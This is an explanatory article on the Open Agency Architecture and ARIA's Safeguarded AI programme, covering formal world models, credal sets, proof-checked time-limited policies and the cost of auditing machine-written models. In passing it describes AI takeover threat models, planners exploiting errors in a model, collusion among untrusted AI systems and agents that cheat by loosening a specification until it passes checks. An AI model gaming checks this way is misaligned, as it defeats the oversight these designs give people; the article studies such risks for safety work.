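# The Open Agency Architecture: formal world models, stakeholder bargaining and time-limited AI policies

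## What the proposal is and what problem it answers

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for getting useful work out of very capable AI systems without trusting them. People and AI systems together write a mathematical model of some part of the world and a list of things that must not happen in it. Other AI systems then search for a way to act. What they find is used only for a limited time, and only if it comes with a proof that the forbidden things are very unlikely according to the model. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published the plan in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a short post that he labelled an early draft. He later developed it into Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

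The post begins with a question Dalrymple asked in an earlier post, *Threat Model*: what is the best strategy for building an AI system that helps to end the "acute risk period" ethically, without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo? The acute risk period is the time when someone could build AI that causes a global catastrophe and no adequate defence exists.

OAA addresses a narrower question than the usual ones about safe AI, which are how to build an AI that shares everything humans value or one that does whatever its operators specify. Dalrymple allows that either might be a useful subproblem, but doubts that solving them is the way to avoid the danger. He more or less accepts the criticism that OAA bypasses the central problem of alignment, if that problem is how to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He calls OAA a compromise, or on an optimistic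 view a contingency plan, and gives short timelines and too little theoretical progress as the reasons for it.

In *Threat Model*, he lists several dangers: a group that uses AI to seize power, an AI system that seizes it for itself, a long series of innocent-looking transactions that pushes people out of the economy, mass persuasion, and militaries that strike first because they cannot trust each other's machines. He addresses these dangers together rather than one by one, starting from a deliberately pessimistic assumption about training. He assumes that when several possible systems would score equally well on the training objective, training will produce the one with the worst consequences for the world. On that assumption, a good training score offers little reassurance, and people need a guarantee about the particular system that training produced.

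Dalrymple also sets a political test. A strategy must leave every member of a coalition of AI decision-makers better off (a strong Pareto improvement), and the coalition must be large enough to carry the strategy out. This is why the plan includes a bargaining procedure as well as mathematical proofs. He was counting on international agreement to use the method or an equivalent one. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he says he no longer thinks such agreement is feasible, though he still believes the technical side could work.

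### Policies, models and proofs

Suppose a controller checks the level of a 100-litre water tank once a minute and opens or closes the inlet valve. Its *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed and done so far. Here, the policy is to open the valve if the level is below 90 litres and close it otherwise. An engineer could write that rule by hand. For harder tasks, engineers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts its policy (usually a neural network) to collect more reward.

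A *world model* is a mathematical description of the tank's possible states and how they change. Here it consists of the water level and three statements: an open valve adds between 0 and 5 litres a minute, a closed valve adds nothing, and households only take water out. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, here that the tank never overflows. If the level is below 90 litres, it will still be below 95 a minute later. If it is 90 or more, the valve is closed and the level cannot rise. So a tank that starts below 95 litres stays below 95.

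No amount of testing could establish this, because the level can take infinitely many values and a tester can try only some of them. But the proof applies only to the model, so if the model leaves out rain getting in through a cracked lid, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct.

### Why Dalrymple distrusted the alternatives

The standard way to make a language model behave is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it towards outputs that people rate highly. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation of the plan that Dalrymple proofread, lists as a premise that neither this method nor any variation on it will suffice. Dalrymple gives his reason in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). A system far more capable than its supervisors can produce plans whose consequences only look good to them, and training that rewards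 approval selects for such plans. OAA therefore doesn't use approval as a training target. People instead audit the written specification, and they look at simulated outcomes only to discover requirements they forgot to write down.

Another approach is interpretability, which means examining a finished network's internals to work out what it will do. Dalrymple shares the worry that people will never fully understand a useful network. His plan doesn't require anyone to understand the policy, because an automated checker can work through the entire network, including the parts that no human can interpret. But people must understand all of the world model, so the plan discards anything the learning systems discover that people can't understand. He thinks this loss is acceptable for models but not for policies. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but the best play is far beyond what humans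 can follow. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he similarly says that good scientific theories tend to be simple, while a good engineering design, such as a graphics chip, can have billions of components.

Testing is not enough here, for the same reason it was not enough with the tank. A network can behave well in every situation its developers tried and still do something else in one they did not try. Only an argument that covers all situations can rule this out.

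Dalrymple bases this argument on what training rewards rather than on measured failures, and he has since changed his mind about how bad the problem is. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour from January 2026, he says getting AI to behave as a good agent now looks much easier than he had thought, because recent models seem to have grasped what goodness is. Alfour disagrees and reports that models still regularly lie when the context doesn't call for it. Dalrymple grants the point about lying.

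### MuZero as the illustration

At its top level, OAA separates three activities: learning what the world is like and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. Dalrymple's example of this separation is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) classes MuZero as model-based reinforcement learning. Model-based methods first learn a model of their surroundings and then plan with it, whereas model-free methods learn a policy, or an estimate of how promising each situation is, directly from experience. MuZero starts without the rules of the game.

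One part of MuZero's network converts the board or screen into an internal state. A second part takes that state and a candidate move and computes the next internal state and the immediate reward. A third estimates, from any internal state, which moves are worth considering and how good the outcome will be. Before each move, MuZero uses these parts together to search possible futures, running 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then favours the moves that the search visited most.

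MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had the rules built in, and slightly exceeded it at Go. On Atari, it beat the best previous model-free program in 42 of 57 games. Dalrymple remarks that MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so one big network trained end to end is not always the most capable option.

MuZero only partly supports OAA. It is good evidence that planning against a learned model can be powerful, but it does not show how powerful planning would be if people also had to be able to read the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require MuZero's internal states to match the real state of the game, so the program can invent any internal rules that lead to good planning. OAA needs a readable model, and Dalrymple concedes that this makes his hypothesis more speculative. MuZero also learns its model, policy and estimates of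 success jointly, so the model contains only what bears on scoring, whereas Dalrymple wants a purely descriptive model, with people's wishes written separately. Extra planning helped much less on Atari than in Go, with performance levelling off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate on Atari.

### From a model to a deployed policy

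Dalrymple breaks the architecture into about ten components and says that his confidence falls as the detail increases. One of his examples of a bounded task, from a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, is having robots install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures. The robots would talk to people only from a highly structured script.

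Before any modelling, an agenda-setting system helps the stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI "modellers" then draft formal descriptions of the relevant facts, which here would include roofs, wiring, the robots' movements and the places where birds nest. People review these drafts much as programmers review code, and a version-control system records who has approved which piece and where the stakeholders have agreed to disagree. AI "elicitors" help people state their desiderata (what they want and want to avoid) in the same formal language. Some elicitors also generate scenarios that satisfy every written rule but that people would hate, so that someone can add the missing rule. For example, a robot might never touch a nest but drive the birds away with noise.

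Planning comes next. Reinforcement learning produces policies inside the model under various weightings of the desiderata, while a simulator with formal guarantees works out how the current policy could go wrong and supplies those cases for further training. The model itself is a whole set of probability distributions, since often nobody can justify choosing just one. A proof has to hold for all of them. If *M* is the set, *π* the policy and *ε* the highest probability of harm that the stakeholders will accept, the proof must establish that

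P(harm | *m*, *π*) ≤ *ε* for every *m* in *M*.

Very capable, untrusted AI systems can help find this proof. Their ingenuity affects how long the search takes but not whether the result is correct, because a separate verified program checks the proof.

A bargaining solver then calculates how much each policy is worth to each stakeholder. It selects a policy that can't be improved for one stakeholder without making another worse off. The stakeholders receive reports on that policy and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide whether the policy is ready to deploy, by a weighted majority vote or another procedure they prefer.

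The deployed policy works at a high level of abstraction. It delegates narrow jobs, such as mounting a single panel, to policies with very short time horizons, and a large ensemble of separate estimators combines the sensor readings to estimate what is happening. There is no settled answer for how long the top-level policy should run. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week, with a minute for the narrow policies, while in Dalrymple's post the founding coalition sets a limit of some number of decades. If people are unhappy with the result when the time is up, they can revise the model or the desiderata and start again.

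The name and much of this structure come from Eric Drexler, who proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind with goals. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler describes a system where some AIs propose plans, independent ones criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen steps within set budgets and schedules. Dalrymple adopted this division of roles and was also convinced by Drexler's argument that good design can make collusion between AI systems very unlikely. Drexler relies on readable plans and plenty of independent critics. Dalrymple added the formal world model, the proof and the bargaining solver.

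### Four hypotheses, and what happens if one is false

Dalrymple rests the plan on four hypotheses:

- *Scientific sufficiency:* it is feasible to build a world model that is accurate enough to help end the acute risk period and that human experts still fully understand.
- *Deontic sufficiency:* people can write down a set of understandable requirements that, if met, make an existential catastrophe very unlikely, and that a policy can in fact meet.
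- *Model-checking feasibility:* AI-assisted proof search will become able, soon enough to matter, to establish trustworthy bounds on how a capable policy performs in the model.
- *Time-bounded optimisation:* developers can train policies that perform well up to a deadline without locking in the world's course beyond it.

He finds all four plausible. He also claims that if any one is false, people would be able to tell before deployment, so the attempt would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

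This is convincing for model checking. In a reply beneath *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple explains that the provable bounds might be too loose to justify confidence in a policy, in which case the policy is never deployed. A specification that is too strict has much the same effect, since no policy satisfies it and nothing gets built. Dalrymple thinks the plan is most likely to fail through this sort of paralysis. Such a failure would be harmless in itself but would still have a downside. Kolly and Segerie think the plan can't be completed without AI close to human-level generality, and by then other developers may be deploying systems with no such checks.

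The claim is much less secure when the problem involves something nobody wrote down. A model that omits the cracked lid still yields a valid proof about the tank, and a specification with no rule about noise still permits the robot that empties every nest in the street. Neither omission makes a proof fail, so detection depends on the human reviewers and the AI systems that generate awkward scenarios for them. Using a set of models protects against uncertainties that people can name but cannot put a probability on. As Kolly and Segerie acknowledge, it does not solve the problem of facts that nobody has thought to consider.

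## Building a formal model of the world with AI help

OAA's proofs apply only to the world model, so the work has to start there. In a reply beneath his 2022 post, Dalrymple describes this stage as mostly consolidating what scientists already understand, and patching any places where a clever planner could infer that the accepted theory is slightly wrong and exploit the error. He does not expect much new science at this stage, and the ingenuity comes later, in the search for good policies. But formalizing existing science is still an enormous job, and he thinks people would find it hard without AI.

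### Drafts, reviews and versions

Suppose some engineers want to model a regional power grid. An agenda-setting system suggests what to add next, say the effect of storms on overhead lines. A modeller AI reads the relevant papers and fault records and proposes a patch, a small formal change that adds wind speed as a variable and relates it to line failures. In *Safeguarded AI*, his first programme thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) says modellers would need to extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, extract equations from scientific papers, propose corrections to inconsistent data, and sometimes conjecture a model from measurements alone.

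An expert on overhead lines then comments on the patch, asks for changes and eventually approves it. Kolly and Segerie specify that each patch should be small enough for one expert in the field to understand completely, but this doesn't guarantee that people can audit the whole resulting model. Some modellers search for sequences of events that the current model permits but that an expert would find very surprising, such as a line that carries more power the hotter it gets. Such an example usually means that the model is missing a rule.

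Programmers use version-control systems such as Git to record who changed which line and to let people work on parallel copies. OAA's system would also record who has reviewed each piece of the model, what they said about it, and whose judgement the other stakeholders defer to. The model can include competing theories, so experts don't have to settle every dispute before the work can continue. Kolly and Segerie expect the result to look more like a collection of world models than a single one.

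The desiderata need their own version control, because people write them in the model's vocabulary. Suppose one of them is that no hospital may lose power for more than a minute. If a later patch replaces "hospital" with separate wards and back-up generators, someone has to rewrite that desideratum in the new terms.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, describes a more ambitious storage system in the 2026 version of the thesis (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). It would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. Many AI agents could then work on their own copies at once, and when two edits clash, the system would identify the constraint they violate, not just the lines of text that differ. For example, if one engineer raises the failure rate of a line and another has used the old rate in a proof, the system should catch the conflict. These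 are still design goals. ARIA had also planned to fine-tune specialised modellers under Technical Area 2, which then covered machine learning, but cancelled that work in the 2025 pivot because general-purpose models were improving faster than it had expected.

### Sets of probabilities instead of single ones

Kolly and Segerie set out the model's mathematical form. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A* and a set of observations *O*. An observation function from *S* to *O* gives what the sensors show in each state, which is usually only part of what is going on. A transition rule takes the current state and an action and gives information about the next state. In an ordinary probabilistic model that information is one probability distribution over *S*. In OAA it is a set of them:

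*T* : *S* × *A* → *C*(*S*),

where *C*(*S*) is the collection of all credal sets over *S*. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. "Closed" means that it includes its own boundary, so that, at least when there are finitely many states, some member of the set really is the worst one.

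To evaluate a quantity *f* that people want to keep small, such as unmet demand, a planner works out its expected value under every distribution in the set and takes the largest:

worst-case E[*f*] = max of E*ₘ*[*f*] over all *m* in the set.

For a quantity people want to be large, the planner uses the smallest expected value across the set of probabilities. An expected value is linear in the probabilities, so its extreme value always occurs at a corner of the set. If there are only a few corners, the planner can check those and ignore the rest of the set.

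Dalrymple uses sets because often nobody can justify a single distribution, and a lack of data is not the only reason. He points out in the 2024 thesis that some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, so even "all equally likely" has no meaning there. Kolly and Segerie give the example of financial markets. The Black–Scholes model gives a price for an option in ordinary conditions, but an analyst must also allow for an unprecedented kind of crash, and any probability for that would be invented.

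Worst-case reasoning without probabilities fails for a different reason: a planner that must survive every conceivable coincidence, even random heat motion that happens to ruin its plan, will find no policy acceptable. A commenter on Dalrymple's post summarises the hope of combining worst-case reasoning with probabilities. The set of models should be wide enough that, for any dangerous plan, at least one model reveals the danger, but it should keep enough probability that useful policies still pass. The commenter thinks much depends on this and that, if it works, there should be a much smaller example of it working. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed.

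Dalrymple also disagrees on this point with Stuart Russell, whose proposals for provably beneficial AI are otherwise close to his own. Dalrymple now thinks it is plausible to build formal models good enough to prove things about the real world, but probably only if they represent Knightian uncertainty explicitly. He used to share the common objection that no formal model can do this, since a model is not the same as the thing it describes.

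### A power grid with a disputed trend

Let *X* be the number of units by which demand exceeds supply on a grid, so that a negative *X* is a surplus. While a fixed policy runs the grid, *X* rises by one at each step with probability *p* and otherwise falls by one. The experts disagree about *p* and will jointly approve only the claim that it lies between 0.2 and 1/3.

The expected change in one step is

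*p* × (+1) + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

At *p* = 0.2 this is −0.6, and at *p* = 1/3 it is −1/3. Since 2*p* − 1 grows with *p*, the worst case is −1/3. So for any *p* in the agreed range, the shortfall shrinks on average by at least a third of a unit per step.

The credal set here is a line segment. Each point on it gives probability *p* to a rise and 1 − *p* to a fall, and the endpoints are *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 1/3. The value of *p* can change within this range from one step to the next, for instance with the weather, and the bound still holds at every step. If the grid starts in balance, the expected shortfall after 30 steps is at most −10, meaning an expected surplus of at least ten units.

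A Bayesian could give the two corners equal weight, which makes *p* equal to 4/15 and the expected change −7/15, or about −0.47. This estimate is more optimistic, but it depends on a weighting that none of the experts endorsed. Without the probabilities, we would know only that *X* can rise at every step and might reach 30 after 30 steps. The credal set also permits that outcome, but it limits how likely such a run is. Ten rises in a row have a probability of at most (1/3)¹⁰, about 1 in 59,000.

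The guarantee depends on the range the experts choose. If the range is too narrow and the true *p* is 0.4, the expected change is −0.2, and the promised −1/3 is false even though the arithmetic is correct. If they widen the range to between 0.2 and 0.6 to be safe, the worst case becomes +0.2, and they can no longer show that the grid recovers.

### Infra-Bayesianism's short track record

Dalrymple calls his world model "infra-Bayesian", after a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel about how an agent should learn and decide when the true world may not be among its hypotheses. He mostly means credal sets, which researchers have rediscovered many times under other names. He leaves out the theory's most ambitious branch, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which treats the agent as part of the physical world it reasons about. He thinks policies built that way would fail conservative safety requirements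 because they would be too aware of their own situation and would pursue consequences that are too remote. So he draws a fixed boundary between the system and its environment.

In 2023, Kolly and Segerie objected that, as far as they knew, nobody had run an infra-Bayesian simulation. They couldn't tell whether a policy could learn in one or whether the computation would be feasible. Kosoy had also claimed that only three people in the world fully understood the theory's main exposition, which is a problem for an international project. They suggested starting with a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", followed by a model of a smart grid. When one of the two reviewed the plan about two years later, neither existed, and the lack of prototypes had become the reviewer's main worry. A commenter who had studied the theory under Kosoy for half a year could not work out what an infra-Bayesian Super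 Mario would be, and reported that Kosoy couldn't either.

The objection is weaker against credal sets on their own. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers in robust reinforcement learning already judge policies by how they perform under the least favourable member of a set of transition rules, using methods that date back to at least 2005. The grid example is a problem of this kind.

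Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to learn without abandoning good plans. If a worst-case planner makes an observation that rules out half the possible futures, forgets about them and recalculates, the worst remaining model may be a different one, and the planner may drop a plan that it had good reason to adopt. To prevent this, the theory attaches a scale *λ* and an offset *b* to each distribution *μ*, and evaluates a quantity *f* as *λ*E*μ*[*f*] + *b*. When an observation eliminates some futures, their value moves into *b*, so the planner still takes it into account.

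Aryal and colleagues have built the first working agent of this kind. In one test, it chooses between two slot machines whose chances of paying out can change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always plays the second, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. This success is modest, because Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who treated all values in the ranges as equally likely would do the same. The agent also keeps playing the second machine however often the first pays better, which is sensible only if something hostile might be controlling the payouts.

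In a second, more revealing test, one machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better-paying one sometimes costs the player 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which machine is better, but none to whether the world is risky. In the table below, regret is how much less an agent earns than it would if it knew the true world and followed the best policy for it.

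| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case reasoning works like insurance here. Compared with a Bayesian, it gains nothing when the Bayesian's expectations are right, avoids huge losses when they are badly wrong, and has about a hundred times as much regret in worlds that are mostly safe. Dalrymple would presumably accept that regret to avoid a global catastrophe, but a company running a warehouse may not, and it will face a similar tradeoff wherever experts can agree only on a wide range.

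The agent also handles only a small number of outcomes and hypotheses, in problems where nothing carries over from one round to the next. A grid's shortfall does carry over, so the agent can't handle even the simple example above. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions as future work, some of it already under way.

### Joining models of different kinds and sizes

A real grid mixes several kinds of system. Engineers use differential equations to model its frequency, which changes smoothly. They might model equipment failures with a Markov process, in which random jumps depend only on the present state. A Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places, suits repair crews travelling between depots and faults. For demand, engineers might use a probabilistic program, which is a computer program that makes random choices. Events in other fields also affect the grid. In Dalrymple's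 examples, a lockdown changes the demand on the grid, and vaccine research changes the epidemic that caused the lockdown.

The size of the world model is another difficulty. Kolly and Segerie imagine a robot in a room where someone is running a chemistry experiment. The model must include the relevant chemistry to rule out an explosion, but no computer could simulate the whole room molecule by molecule, and without the experiment there would usually be no reason to. So the model needs coarse descriptions that can stand in for fine ones, and a way to move between them. Kolly and Segerie would model nothing below the level of quantum chemistry, arguing that a verified AI will be too cautious to meddle with exotic physics.

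Whoever combines two models has to state how their unknowns are related, because the separate models do not include this information. Suppose two regions each have the grid's range of 0.2 to 1/3 for the chance that a region's shortfall rises. If the regions are independent, the chance that both shortfalls rise in the same step is at most 1/9. If a single storm can hit both regions, that chance could be as high as 1/3.

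The order of events can also change the worst case. Suppose a storm cuts either the northern or the southern line, with equal probability, and nobody can say where the only repair crew will be. If the crew takes its position before the storm, it will be at the wrong end half the time, but if its position can depend on which line fails, in the worst case it will always be at the wrong end. Mathematicians at ARIA's first workshop for the programme, in December 2023, raised a general version of this problem. In the structures they were using to combine probability with Knightian uncertainty, changing the order of two steps can change the answer, which is very inconvenient when writing probabilistic programs.

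ARIA's proposed solution is a *meta-ontology*. An ontology is a list of the kinds of things that exist and how they can be related. A meta-ontology is a framework for writing many such lists. Differential equations are one example, since the same mathematics can describe a spring or an epidemic. Dalrymple wants a framework general enough for continuous and even infinite-dimensional state spaces. Any rule that lets someone infer something about one part of a system's history from another would count as "dynamics". He doesn't want his programme to write the ontology itself, and cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that the world's complexity is endless and that researchers should build in only methods for discovering it.

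The hope is that category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine, can supply this. Ammann observes that Petri nets, electronic circuits and program syntax trees are all diagrams in the same technical sense, so one language of diagrams might represent them all. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of SQL databases.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 projects in this theory strand, known as TA1.1. They include Sam Staton's work at Oxford on categorical probability, Amar Hadzihasanovic's work in Tallinn on Petri nets, and Kosoy's research on learning theory. Together the teams are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. In May 2026, Ammann still described that definition as a goal of the programme, which ends in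 late 2027.

Individual pieces have appeared. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the projects. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that shrinks as a system settles, so finding one shows that the system does settle. The paper's subject bears on another question from the 2023 workshop, whether safety proofs for the parts of a system can yield a proof for the whole. Usable software also exists, such as the Topos Institute's CatColab, where people can build formal models together.

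A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post would have built minimal prototypes to test the plan's most doubtful assumptions before funding so much foundational mathematics, and expects that the prototypes would have failed. The criticism still applies, because nobody can find out whether a grid engineer could use the common language until it exists.

### What language models can already write

The best evidence about modeller AIs comes from software, because researchers can run a program and compare it with the model. They often write the model in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. A TLA+ model consists of variables, a starting condition and a list of actions that change the variables. Researchers pair it with invariants, properties that must hold in every state the model can reach.

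In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) graded such models automatically. They gave language models the source code of eleven real systems and checked whether each resulting TLA+ model had valid syntax, ran without errors and satisfied the invariants. They also recorded what the real system did and checked whether the model could do the same, which they call conformance. Conformance matters most for OAA, since a model that misdescribes the system can still have valid syntax and run without errors.

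The same group reran the test on newer language models and reported the results in May 2026 in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*. Syntax was nearly perfect, but the leading models averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The best of them, Gemini 3.1, reached 81% on invariants. The group calls the typical mistake "textbook modelling". For example, when asked to model Etcd, a widely used database, Claude produced a specification much like the one in the research paper behind Etcd's method and included little of what Etcd's own code does.

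Another example is ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers and sometimes has to elect a leader among them. In the real program, a server's new vote replaces its old one. The formal model that Claude Sonnet wrote kept both, a common pattern in textbooks, so later vote counts could be wrong. It also ignored messages from a later election round until the server had caught up, whereas the real program catches up when it receives such a message and then processes it. As a result, the formal model left out states that the real system enters in every round.

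In a safety proof, omitting a possible state, such as the cracked lid in the water tank example, is more dangerous than including states that can't occur. Those extra states may make a true property impossible to prove, but this only wastes the engineers' time.

Language models do much better when they can test their drafts and try again. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents read a program, infer its invariants, write a TLA+ model and repair it until it matches recorded runs of the real code. The agents must cite evidence for each invariant, which helps keep them from modelling the textbook algorithm instead of the actual program. For example, MongoDB, another database, can be set to treat an entry as committed while most servers hold it only in memory. The textbook rule requires permanent storage, but the agents found MongoDB's weaker rule in the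 project's revision history.

Unchecked agents sometimes cheat by loosening a model until it fits any recording. Specula guards against this by checking that the model allows everything the real program did and doesn't reach states that violate the invariants. It scored full marks for conformance and invariants on the SysMoBench tasks. Cheng and colleagues then ran it on 48 open-source systems, where it found 249 bugs, all of which they reproduced in the real code. In their earlier projects, writing a good specification by hand had taken months. Proving properties of such models is a separate skill, and in *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) the best-scoring AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70.

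This strongly supports the drafting step in OAA, at least for software, but is less informative about grids or epidemics. None of these tests required probabilities, let alone credal sets. Kolly and Segerie suggested teaching that skill by having a language model translate existing models from PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, into plain English, and then training it on the reverse translation. The later review of the plan concluded that ordinary progress in AI had already more or less solved this problem.

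The harder problem is that Specula's success depends on having the real program at hand. Its agents can run the code repeatedly, and when the model and the program disagree, they can read the source to find out why. A power grid has no source code, and its operators won't cause blackouts to collect data. Even in software, recordings include only what happened while they were being made. In one SysMoBench run, the recordings contained no example of a particular locking operation, so the test could not assess how the model handled it. Similarly, the records of a well-run grid contain very few of the failures that a safety proof is supposed to rule out.

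## Whether people can audit a very large machine-written model

When a modeller AI drafts part of a grid model, people have to judge the draft mostly by reading it, and the guarantee depends on how well they do this. A proof checker can confirm that a policy is safe in the model, but not that the model describes the real grid or that the specification matches what people meant.

A rule might say that no hospital may lose power for more than a minute, and its formal version would cover every site that the model labels "hospital". If a modeller AI imports the sites from a database that uses the label "acute care" instead, no site in the model is labelled "hospital", so every policy satisfies the rule, including one that blacks out the whole city. The proof that such a policy satisfies the rule is valid, so a better proof checker would not help. Ammann similarly says of ARIA's programme that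 as AI takes over more of the proving, people increasingly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them.

OAA relies on experts to catch such errors when they review the modellers' patches. Dalrymple cites Google as a precedent. In a reply beneath his 2022 post, he says that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase, and that the code is highly reliable.

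### The price of reading ten million lines

Suppose the model has 10 million lines and three people read each one. Suppose also that a reader gets through 100 lines an hour and spends 1,000 hours a year on this kind of careful reading. The work then takes

(10,000,000 × 3) / (100 × 1,000) = 300 person-years.

At £100,000 per person-year, this costs £30m, about half the budget of ARIA's programme. That is a lot for a research project but not for a national grid.

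All these figures are guesses, and some are much less certain than others. Using two or four readers, or 800 or 1,500 hours a year, changes the answer by less than a factor of two. Reading speed could change it far more, because a list of substations is much quicker to read than a rule about how storms affect a credal set.

| Lines read per hour | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 75 | £7.5m |
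| 100 | 300 | £30m |
| 10 | 3,000 | £300m |

So the time needed to audit a model of this size depends mainly on reading speed. The model's size is even less certain than the reading speed. Dalrymple hopes that the best formal descriptions will be surprisingly compact, because the world may have "natural abstractions", concepts that very different minds would find useful for describing it. But if the model grew to 3 billion lines, closer to the size of Google's codebase, reading it at 100 lines an hour would take 90,000 person-years.

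The estimate also leaves out how patches affect each other. If each patch has 200 lines, the model contains 50,000 patches and about 1.25 billion pairs. Even if only one pair in 10,000 interacts in a way that matters, someone has to think about 125,000 pairs, and a person reviewing one patch at a time may never see them.

### Errors that survive a valid proof

Formally verified software has the same weakness. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions, and most of it has a machine-checked proof of correctness. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that all of its known bugs were outside the verified parts, in the specification and in unverified code that the proof assumes is correct, mostly the final step that prints the instructions. This is good evidence for formal proof and shows where reviewers should look. In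 an earlier study cited by *MutDafny* (2025), Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three verified distributed systems, and some of the faults came from wrong or incomplete specifications.

Ordinary review does not reliably catch such mistakes. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes a second look at C code that Amazon Web Services had already verified. Amazon had used code review and measurements of how much code the checks exercised to build confidence in the specifications, but the second look still found significant specification bugs, some of them years old. One report prompted Amazon to audit a large amount of related code. Some of the faulty specifications contained requirements that no run of the program could reach, so these requirements could never fail, much like the hospital rule. Software can detect this particular mistake automatically.

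*AuXSpec* (2026) gives an idea of how common specification errors are. It includes 300 programming problems with specifications in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. One author compared every specification with its plain-English description, without AI help. This review and attempts at proofs uncovered errors in 22 problems, including 14 with errors in the specification. Nine of those 14 already had a valid proof that a runnable test agreed with the formal specification, but the test and the specification contained the same mistake. The reviewer missed two specification errors that were found only through proof attempts.

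If the 50,000 patches had specification errors at the same rate, about 2,300 would be faulty. A reader who misses two errors in 14 would leave about 330 of them. Three such readers would leave about seven if they missed errors independently, but still about 330 if they all missed the same ones. Real reviewers would probably fall in between. World models may also be harder to read than short programming problems. Rewarding a planner for good results in the model also encourages it to exploit whatever errors remain.

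### Whether machine translations keep the meaning

A modeller AI often has to translate an expert's English into formal language. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested this on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. Their AI agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced a Lean statement that compiled (was formally well-formed) for 87.2% of them, but two language models acting as judges both accepted the translation's meaning for only 57.7%. Human reviewers then examined all 67 statements that compiled but that the judges had not both accepted, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

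One of the mistranslated statements was that any non-empty set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematics library assigns them the zero matrix as a placeholder. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions without containing the identity, which makes the translated statement false. Someone who knows the mathematics but not this convention could easily approve it. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

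The agent could read the compiler's error messages and try again. Across several versions of the agent, this raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but statements that failed the test of meaning accounted for 22 of those points. An AI that keeps editing until the errors disappear can end up with a statement that compiles but doesn't mean what was intended.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted GPT-6 Astra's and Claude Opus 5.5's translations of 83% of the statements, even though they had no tools and only one attempt. A further AI review classed only four of their 54 rejected translations as real errors. However, Opus 5.5 did part of that review, including checking its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the models' true error rates are unknown. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

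As translators improve, a different problem appears. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the share of a judge's rejections that are real errors. Let *e* be the share of translations that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of correct ones that it rejects. The answer is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

Suppose *m* and *f* are both 10% and the judge screens the 50,000 patches. If 1% of the patches are wrong, it flags 450 of the 500 wrong ones along with 4,950 correct ones. People who read only the flagged patches skip almost nine-tenths of the reading, but 11 of every 12 patches they read are correct, and 50 wrong patches go unread. This helps a lot if the aim is to improve the model, but less if a single wrong patch can undo the guarantee.

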